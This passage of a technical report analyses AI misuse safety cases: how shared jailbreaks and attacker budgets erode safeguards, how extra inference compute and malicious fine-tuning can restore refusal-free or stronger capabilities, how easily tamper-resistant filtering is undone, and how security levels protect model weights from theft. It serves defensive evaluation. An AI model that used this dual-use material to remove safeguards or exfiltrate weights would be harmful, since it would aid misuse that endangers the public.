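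A developer also shouldn't replace E(r) with its average, because some attackers get lucky. Suppose half of the attackers find a way past the safeguards immediately and the other half need 20 weeks. The average is still 10 weeks, but the lucky half succeed after 10 weeks and the others after 30. The share who succeed rises from 10% to 13.3% under the slow drop-off, and from 1.1% to 6.8% under the fast one. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random quantity and plot a separate curve for each member of the red team before combining them.

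### A shared jailbreak and a larger budget

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no effort to use, E(r) falls to zero. Until the developer fixes the safeguards, success takes 10 weeks again, as it would without them. Risk doubles under the slow drop-off and rises about twelvefold under the fast one, where the safeguards had seemed to work best.

Money, by contrast, can shorten every part of the project. If a better-funded group hires a specialist and so needs half as much time for everything, it takes 5 weeks with an unprotected model, 10 with a safeguarded one and 20 with no model. The table gives U, the added deaths per year, for novices and for this group. It assumes that the group is as persistent as novices, which may underestimate the persistence of attackers who have paid for a specialist. The threshold is still 300.

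| Attackers and situation | Attempts per year | Weeks to succeed with the model | Slow drop-off | Fast drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, safeguards working | 10 | 20 | 500 (fails) | 110 (passes) |
| Novices, shared jailbreak | 10 | 10 | 1,500 (fails) | 1,350 (fails) |
| Better-funded, safeguards working | 10 | 10 | 1,000 (fails) | 1,240 (fails) |
| Better-funded but rarer, safeguards working | 2 | 10 | 200 (passes) | 250 (passes) |
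| Better-funded but rarer, shared jailbreak | 2 | 5 | 600 (fails) | 920 (fails) |

The conclusion that the model is safe holds at a larger budget only if few attackers have that budget, and it never holds if a jailbreak is shared. Even when each group of attackers passes on its own, the total can fail, because the threshold applies to all attackers together. Under the fast drop-off, novices add 110 deaths and the rarer, richer group adds 250, so each is below the threshold of 300 but the total is 360. Clymer and colleagues avoid adding the groups together only by claiming that the model does not help anyone but novices enough to matter.

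For better-funded attackers, the fast drop-off gives the higher figures. If people give up quickly, hardly any would have finished the 20 weeks of work needed without the model, so nearly all the deaths count as uplift. So an author can't pick one of the two curves as the cautious choice for every attacker.

The pass for novices is also sensitive to attack time. If a larger budget cut every duration by a fifth, success with safeguards would take 16 weeks, and U under the fast drop-off would be 296, just below the threshold. If it cut them by a quarter, U would be about 380, above the threshold. A developer relying on this result therefore has to know, to within a few weeks, how much time an attacker could save by spending more.

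### A month to respond

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that promises to correct a rising risk within a month. They don't claim that safeguards will hold forever. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate many attackers who start on random dates. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and from then on each attacker progresses as fast as they would with an unprotected model, continuing from the point they had already reached.

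Risk rises gradually in this simulation because most attackers still have a lot of work to do. With the paper's example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who needs one month has two months to spare.

That margin depends on the settings. In the invented example with novices and the fast drop-off, everyone works twice as fast once the jailbreak appears, so someone who has done 16 of the 20 weeks needs only two more. The yearly rate of added deaths then changes as follows:

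| Time since the jailbreak | Added deaths, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Before | 110 |
| Just after | 220 |
| 2 weeks | 370 |
| 4 weeks | 600 |
| 8 weeks | 1,640 |
| More than 10 weeks | 1,350 |

The rate crosses 300 in the second week, so a month would be too slow. It overshoots its final level because people who were already partway through finish alongside people who started later. But the rate is annual, so a short time at 600 causes fewer than 600 deaths. If the developer cut off access after four weeks and nobody succeeded later because of the jailbreak, the jailbreak would have caused about 21 extra deaths, and the total for the year would be about 130. Whether the developer has kept its promise therefore depends on whether the threshold limits the risk at every moment or the total for a year, and the safety case should specify which.

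The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when. That seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who had given up or never started.

Attackers might also hoard answers. Someone with a universal jailbreak could make all 100 requests in one afternoon, and the developer could not take the answers back. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that novices gain nothing from requests beyond a fixed number per day, three in their example. This assumption is reasonable if most questions arise only when something goes wrong in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend for instructions an attacker could collect in advance.

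A month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such threats as an open problem. They also find their kind of argument hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers. Many cyberattacks are this fast, need only a few answers, or both. The criminal gang in Zhang's example, which moves on in less than a week, would not count as making an attempt, because it never works for two weeks. For threats this fast, the developer would have to show that the risk is acceptable even while the safeguards are down.

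### Requests and their order

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the equations. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error should overstate the risk. Making several of them conservative is harder than it sounds.

These estimates assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. Real attackers would look for a way around the difficult ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 requests take two weeks of evasion in total and the other 20 take eight. If an attacker could get those 20 answers from textbooks or another company's model in three weeks, the safeguards would add five weeks instead of ten. Success would then take 15 weeks, and the share of attackers who succeed would rise from 10% to 13.3% under the slow drop-off and from 1.1% to 3.9% under the fast one.

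The red team in the safety case has more freedom than a real attacker because it can choose the order of its requests, while an attacker needs answers at particular stages of the work. Allowing this is cautious, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the red team still gets no credit for answers from other sources.

Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper limit for Q, the number of requests per day, to keep the argument conservative. This is right for testing how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks, since an attacker who can use more answers per day gains more before the patch arrives. But it seems wrong for the equation for p₂, where a higher Q makes the safeguards look stronger, so the cautious value is a low one. If the equation assumes ten requests a week but an attacker makes only five, ten weeks of work involves 50 requests, and the safeguards add five weeks instead of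 ten.

Measurements of Q are scarce. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that together model making a virus. Those with access to AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If safeguards had added ten minutes to every prompt, evasion would have taken nearly four hours a day, as long as the laboratory session. But an attacker may need several prompts to get one useful answer, and many prompts are harmless, so 23 overstates the number of harmful requests.

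### Attempts and other effects of the model

The equations use the same number of attempts, a, with and without the model. But more people might try if a model could help them. If the number rose from 10 to 15 a year, the safeguarded model in the example would lead to 1,500 deaths under the slow drop-off. Subtracting the 500 deaths that would have happened anyway gives a U of 1,000, so a 50% rise in attempts would double the uplift.

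*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lets all of these quantities change. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor was mainly responsible. This approach also suits attackers who make many short attempts, whom Clymer and colleagues exclude with their two-week minimum.

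Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs, but it could also make each successful attack more harmful. Righetti estimates that lone attackers would cause about 14,000 expected deaths a year if AI became good at coaching people through laboratory work and planning, without further safeguards. If AI could also identify viruses likely to cause an epidemic, the estimate would rise to 50,000. Safeguards may also reduce risk by deterring people who fear that the developer will report them to the police, but the equations don't account for this.

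Assuming that attempts are independent is a less serious problem, because it doesn't change the expected harm as long as the average chance of success is right. The assumption matters more to a developer who also wants to limit the chance of a very bad year, which U doesn't measure.

The assumption that the claims in a safety case are independent is a bigger problem. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that high confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it, and that simple ways of combining the claims often make this doubtful assumption. Clymer and colleagues' argument has about ten lower claims. If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, but 95% if they are either all true or all false. The real figure is probably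 in between, because several of the claims rest on the judgement of experts, who may make the same mistakes.

### Inputs that experts guess

Apart from the evasion cost, nearly every input is an expert's estimate. Two surveys show how uncertain such estimates are. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later survey on a similar question. The median was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

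Parry and colleagues could also check some of the guesses. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, 77 people predicted how many of the novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, everyone | 12% | 27% |
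| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were furthest from the result. A developer who used their estimate of 40% for p₁ would have overstated the success rate nearly eightfold. That error is on the cautious side, but the virologists also overestimated how many would succeed without AI, and setting p₀ too high makes the uplift look smaller.

Trials like this one measure p₀ and p₁ directly, but the estimates can still be far off. So few novices finished the core tasks that the results are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.6. Each participant had only 156 hours of laboratory time, about four full-time weeks, so the trial can't show what happens after 10 or 20 weeks. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

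Experts in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers (a) and the damage (D), than about probabilities. This is a problem for the uplift model because it multiplies by both a and D, so a tenfold error in either becomes a tenfold error in U. For an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, Righetti's 90% range for D is 100,000 to 10 million deaths.

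### Conservative values and false alarms

Clymer and colleagues answer such doubts by saying that a developer can choose conservative values. But too much caution leads to the "crying wolf" they also warn about.

Modest caution about each input can add up to a false alarm. Suppose that U is the product of five uncertain inputs, that the best estimate of U is 50 deaths a year, and that each input has a 5% chance of being more than twice its best estimate. A developer who doubles all five inputs multiplies U by 32, to 1,600, and withholds the model because this is above the threshold of 300. But it is unlikely that all five inputs are that far off. If their errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that are multiplied together), there is only a 5% chance that U is more than 4.7 times its best estimate, or about 235, which is still below the threshold.

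A developer can avoid compounding cautious estimates by giving each input a range and combining the ranges by simulation, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend. The simulation also has to account for correlated errors. If the same experts supplied all five inputs and were too optimistic about every one, 32 could be closer to the truth than 4.7.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues did all this for nine kinds of cyberattack, but they still advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. A developer can help by reporting how far each input could move before the conclusion changed. For example, with novices and the fast drop-off, U stays below 300 as long as each success kills fewer than about 2,700 people. Judging whether an attack could kill more than that may be easier for a reviewer than agreeing on a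 single figure for D.

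## Attackers who spend compute on making the model more capable

A developer can also argue that safeguards hardly matter because the model couldn't do the harmful task even without them. Clymer and colleagues rely on this kind of argument, called an inability argument, for everyone except novices.

The evidence that a model can't do a task is that testers tried to get it to do the task and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. If the testers spent $10 on elicitation, their failure is weak evidence that an attacker with $10,000 would also fail. An inability argument therefore also has to assume an attacker budget, in this case for improving the model rather than getting past its safeguards.

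### More computing at the time of use

A model uses more tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes, when it works longer on a problem, checks its results or starts again after a mistake. Testers usually limit tokens to save money. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published a test of whether these limits lead testers to underestimate what models can do. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on leading models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, or roughly 40 million words, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

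AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If a developer considered a 20% success rate dangerous, this model would pass a test limited to 2 million tokens, although it would reach 20% at about 14 million.

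Long attempts are cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. Testing gets expensive because evaluators need to run many tasks and attempt each one several times.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed a larger set of AISI's results, in which ten models each made five attempts at 71 cyber tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so even these scores are lower bounds. The testers told the models whether they had succeeded, which is realistic for much hacking because an exploit either works or doesn't.

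Models can complete longer tasks when they have more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, measured by how long a human expert would take. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

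Testing with small token budgets also understates how fast models are improving. AISI estimated that task length doubles every 4.7 months, using tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same correction applied to the 4.7 months, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. In the earlier example of an $80,000 attack and a $10,000 budget, the attacker could then afford the attack after about 9 months instead of 14.

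More tokens don't always help. On a test of medical advice, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the cyber tasks it failed, yet a much larger limit barely improved its success rate. So a tester can't assume a model that hits the limit would have succeeded with more tokens. AISI finds the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Extra tokens may therefore matter less for laboratory biology, where checking the work often requires an experiment that takes days.

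The limit can even change which model looks most dangerous. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) varied the budget from $1 to $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at the low end because its tokens cost more, but it could achieve the best results of any model tested with a large enough budget. Returns diminished as budgets grew. Going from 30 to 60 minutes per task helped much more than going from 60 to 90.

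### What eight GPU hours add

An attacker with an open model can also adapt the system around it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, no outside help and no access to a stronger model. The paper tests an open coding model with 32 billion parameters on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of the puzzles with one attempt at each. The eight GPU hours cost under $36 and raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

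Part of this gain comes from retrying, because the 58% is for a single attempt and the higher figure allows several. The budget allowed up to 33 attempts at each puzzle, or 15 if the model learned from its earlier failures. The second approach worked better. An attacker can retry freely on their own copy of a program, but not against a live system that locks out intruders. Wei and colleagues found larger gains in the first case and recommend assessing the two separately.

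The puzzles were easy and the model is now old, so the 81% figure doesn't show what today's models can do. But the result is a problem for any inability argument that rests on one attempt per task. A model that scored safely below a threshold in such a test could cross it if an attacker spent the price of a restaurant meal on compute.

### Further training of open or stolen weights

Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights can also train the model further. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous such training could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of training "malicious fine-tuning".

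The testers assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, $1 million to $10 million. The testers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

The training brought the model's refusals of harmful requests close to zero without damaging its other abilities. It also raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

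| Field | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Biology, outside tests | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Cyber, competition puzzles | Slight improvement, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
| Cyber, simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

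OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI released the model after its safety advisers concluded that it had not reached High capability in either field.

This is a much stronger inability argument than one based on the released model alone, which would have refused many of the questions. It still has gaps. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The seven-figure budget is also the imagined attacker's, so a reviewer would want to know what OpenAI's own training runs cost.

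Repeated attempts could make up for some of the model's weakness in hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

### How much training a defence can withstand

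Developers would like to release tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards are hard to undo with this kind of retraining. Claims about tamper resistance are hard to compare, partly because some count training examples and others count training steps. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other people test them, the best last only several hundred steps. Some of this gap may come from the units, since a step usually covers a batch of examples. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples. *TamperBench* (2026) also finds that studies differ in their attacks, assumed attackers and measures of success, and tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open models.

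Removing dangerous material before training starts has produced one of the strongest results against this kind of attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, with no visible harm to the models' general abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as models with defences added after training could withstand. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool.

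Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that training on 305 million tokens takes about ten hours on an H200 chip and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present their models as resisting 10,000 steps of training, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost ability. Either way, the experiment covers only an attacker who spends about $50 on computing. That attacker would also need suitable text and enough skill to train a model.

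Maiwald and colleagues found something similar for models that work with proteins instead of language. They removed virus proteins from the training data. Restoring the lost performance cost $47 to $79 for their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

The cost rises with the size of the model. By a standard estimate of training compute, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.25% to 0.42% of the compute used to train it. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the training text. If similar shares held for a model that cost $100 million to train, undoing the filter would cost about $55,000 to $420,000, which is too much for an OC2 attacker but not for an OC3 operation. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and an attacker might not find enough relevant text.

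A newer method makes retraining harder still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with 1 billion parameters. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore that knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, it would cost about $1,000, an OC1 amateur's entire budget.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that an unfiltered model can easily gain the same apparent resistance as a filtered one, even though it still contains the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove. The slow recovery in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore depend on how the model represents what it knows, not on missing information. If so, an attacker with a better method might need far fewer steps. A developer who cites a number of steps should treat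 it as the result for one kind of attack, not as a minimum for all attacks.

### Which attackers the tests cover

Maiwald and colleagues assume a rental price of $4 an hour for an H100 in October 2026. At that price, Wei and colleagues' eight hours cost $32. The table compares the computing in each test with the money available to attackers in RAND's tiers:

| Test | Cost of computing | Compared with the tiers |
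|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, whole allowance | $32 | 3% of OC1's budget |
| O'Brien and colleagues, one training run | About $50 | 5% of OC1's budget |
| AISI, most expensive cyber attempt | Under $60 | Under 6% of OC1's budget |
| Wallace and colleagues, assumed attacker | $1 million to $10 million | All of OC3's budget, and up to all of OC4's |

Wei and colleagues improved their model for $32, so attackers in every tier can afford to do the same. But when a model fails a task after $60 of computing, or a defence survives $50 of training, attackers in every tier might still succeed, because even an amateur could pay for more than 15 such attempts.

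Of the four, only OpenAI's test comes close to covering the attackers developers worry about most. A million dollars buys 250,000 H100-hours, or about ten days on 1,000 chips, but an OC3 group would have less than that for computing because it also has to pay its ten members out of its million. An OC4 operation is harder to rule out because it could spend as much and also assign 100 people for a year to collecting specialist data, which Wallace and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their test. The test does not cover OC5, because a state with $1 billion could train a comparable model itself.

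### Choosing a test budget

The simplest rule is for testers to spend what the attacker would spend. This is fairer than an arbitrary limit, but it can be very expensive, because an attacker can spend the whole budget on one target while a tester has to cover many. A test with 71 tasks and five attempts at each would cost $3.55 million if every attempt got an OC2 attacker's $10,000, compared with $3,550 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt.

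Matching the attacker's spending may also not be enough, since attackers may use the money better than the testers, or better methods may appear before the next test. A developer can allow for this by spending more than the attacker would, or by using more skilled people and better tools, as OpenAI did. A small margin adds little. In AISI's figures, 20 times the budget made the longest task the model could manage seven times as long. On that trend, doubling the budget would lengthen it by only 57%, while ten times the budget would make it about 4.5 times as long.

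If matching an attacker's budget is too expensive, a developer can test at several smaller budgets, plot the results and extend the line. If AISI's trend continued, another twentyfold increase, to 1 billion tokens, would take the best models from 14-hour tasks to 98-hour ones. An attempt would then cost about $200 on average and at most $1,200, so an OC2 attacker could afford several. Budgets this large can already be productive. In an Epoch AI test described by AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress on rebuilding existing software where earlier models could not.

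Extrapolation can overestimate performance if it levels off soon after the last measurement, or underestimate it if a better method makes it rise faster. AISI lists predicting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones as an open question. A developer who relies on a trend should therefore check it with a few attempts at the full compute budget on the tasks that matter most.

If performance stops improving well below the attacker's budget, the tester can reasonably stop there. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and their length until the gains end, and showing that they have ended. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is an invented example, in which every attempt uses its full limit:

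| Limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $50 |
| $5 | 25% | $20 |
| $20 | 30% | $67 |

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget where this cost is lowest, here $5. That is right for modelling a criminal who will attack any vulnerable company and can give up on difficult targets. It could mislead a developer worried about a state that wants one particular target, because some tasks may be solvable only in the $20 attempts. For that attacker, evaluators should keep raising the budget until the success rate stops rising, even if each extra success is expensive.

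### Budgets for released weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again next year and restrict it if attacks take less effort by then. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so its tests before release have to cover everything attackers will be able to do with the weights later.

Suppose that cheaper chips and better methods halve the cost of getting a given performance out of a released model every eight months. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train new models at about this rate, but progress with old weights may be slower. An attacker with a fixed $10,000 could then afford the following:

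| Years after release | Value of the same work at the prices and methods of the release date |
|---|---|
| 1 | $28,000 |
| 3 | $226,000 |
| 5 | $1.8 million |

On this assumption, a $1 million test covers the OC2 attacker for about four and a half years. For an attacker who can spend $1 million on computing, the same test is enough only on the day of release. To cover that attacker for three years, the developer would have to spend about $23 million.

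Attackers can improve an old model only so far. AISI found that older models gained less from larger token budgets than newer ones, so cheap compute may add little to a model that can't use it well. Attackers will also move on to newer models. Puri found that the size of open model needed to reach a particular benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. This shortens the time during which anyone would prefer an older model, though it doesn't make that model any more dangerous.

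Requiring developers to consider attacks arbitrarily far in the future has the same flaw as assuming that attackers have an unlimited budget. Over enough years, somebody could turn almost any model into a dangerous one, so a developer who had to rule this out could never release anything.

The objection is correct about unlimited foresight, but it doesn't justify testing only for today's attackers. A developer can ask just how much money the weights would save an attacker. If making a dangerous model costs $3 million from the released weights and $3.5 million from the best open model already available, the release saves the attacker $500,000. If starting from the open model costs $50 million instead, the release saves $47 million and lets many more groups afford the attack. The developer can then look only as far ahead as the date by which it expects others to have published equally useful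 weights.

OpenAI's gpt-oss model card commits the company to testing "a reasonable range" of the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, but does not specify a number of years. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with existing models, and gave more weight to what it added beyond them than earlier OpenAI releases had. They found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

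They also warn that this reasoning can allow a large increase in ability through small steps. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last, no single release looks important, but ten of them add 30 points. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on ability, tested for a stated budget and number of years, above which it will not publish weights whatever its competitors have released.

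## Protecting model weights against each attacker tier

A developer that keeps a model's weights private has to stop anyone from stealing them, because a theft is as hard to undo as a release. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are commonly used to measure this protection. RAND designed each level to withstand attackers in the operational capacity (OC) tier with the same number, so a safety case that relies on SL3 protection assumes an OC3 attacker.

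### How RAND derived the levels

RAND first listed 38 routes to a model's weights, ranging from ordinary hacking to bribery and armed break-ins. It included a route if there was evidence that someone had used it against a real system, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each of the five tiers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The 190 scores are rough summaries of opinion, not calculated averages.

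Finally, RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level at which it was needed. For example, if a route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, the defence against it first appears at SL3. RAND and its experts then adjusted the lists, partly to add backup defences.

Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer worried only about criminals can leave these eight undefended, but one worried about states has to defend against them all. RAND suspects that many companies haven't considered these routes.

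States are also better at the other routes, so RAND asks for more independent layers of security at each step: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The table shows the chance that an attacker gets through every layer, depending on the chance of beating each one:

| Chance of beating one layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
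| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |

Two layers of security are plenty against an attacker who rarely gets through one, but even eight may not be enough against an attacker who usually does. These estimates assume that the layers fail independently, though one bribed administrator might get an attacker through several at once.

RAND's scores help a developer choose defences, but they can't be used as the p in a safety claim because they don't measure how often a system with those defences would withstand attack. The scores are for a target with only SL1 defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

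For the upper levels, even the choice of defences is uncertain. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's definitions reflect this uncertainty. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority ones.

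### From SL3 to SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project involving AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists, published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, concentrate on measures that take years to prepare. The table combines examples from their draft, for SL5, with RAND's measures for SL3 and SL4:

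| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats; more than one person approves sensitive access | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Five grades of vetting; two people with top clearance present in protected areas |
| Hardware | Dedicated devices for weights | Chips that protect data while using it; hardware limits on output | AI chips that protect the model even from the computer they are in |
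| Networks | Central, restricted storage of weights | Isolated storage with few connections | No connection to outside networks |
| Sites | Guarded or locked data centres, searched for intruders and hidden devices | More guards; no personal devices near the weights | Shielded rooms with interlocking entrance doors |

**Staff.** Under the draft, everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two grades, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It screens people in the highest grade again every 13 months, and only they may enter protected areas without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this screening is enough against a state, because a private company can use only the sources the law allows.

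AI chips need features that current products lack. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protections depend on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't built to withstand physical attacks. The draft requires a chip that keeps the weights secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so AI developers have to request them before the design is final.

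**Networks.** The draft puts the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" within a network that is also cut off from the outside. A physical limit on outgoing data is the last defence. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they take up terabytes, which is too much to memorise and hard to move unnoticed.

A limit of one megabit per second on outgoing data would still let out about 20,000 words of text a second, but a thief would need 185 days to copy a two-terabyte model. That could work well for a model that only the developer's own researchers use. But if a million customers were each reading five words a second, the limit would have to be about 240 megabits per second, and a thief could copy the model in under 19 hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output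 that has to leave.

The rooms that house the weights follow US government rules for handling highly classified information. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so their racks need shielding that cuts the signals' power by a factor of ten billion.

### What the steps cost

Published cost estimates are scarce. RAND finds that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level but gives no figures. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 sites would require tens of billions of dollars. That estimate doesn't separate the cost of security from that of an ordinary data centre of the same size, so it can't show how much moving from SL4 to SL5 would add.

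Protecting weights against stronger attackers slows research more. At SL3, researchers can still use the weights, but only through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more, because the developer has to limit the ways into the system until specialists can check all of them, often by hand.

At SL5, security takes priority even over keeping the service running. In RAND's example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. The Task Force's draft also bans interactive programming inside the enclaves, where all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. If testing and signing took an hour per change, a researcher who now tries 20 changes one at a time in an eight-hour day could try only eight. Thiergart and colleagues reduce this delay by allowing faster experiments elsewhere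 on the isolated network, without direct access to the weights.

Training one model at several sites may become impossible with current methods, because each enclave has to be in a single facility and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange training updates on such media once a day, but they list the problem as an open question.

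Responding to an alarm is expensive too. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), another think-tank report, notes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. At $4 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $9.6 million, almost the whole budget of an OC4 operation. A developer would be reluctant to stop them for an alarm that was probably false.

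### What can be built now

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that SL5 data centres for running trained models "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

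The new claim covers only centres that run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside, so it is much narrower than a claim that AI developers could now work at SL5. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so the claim is based on how mature the parts are rather than on experience with a finished centre.

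A secure centre protects only the copy of the model inside it. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing the weights from the developer's training site and a 2% chance of stealing them from the secure centre, its total chance is about 22%. Making the secure centre perfect would reduce that only to 20%.

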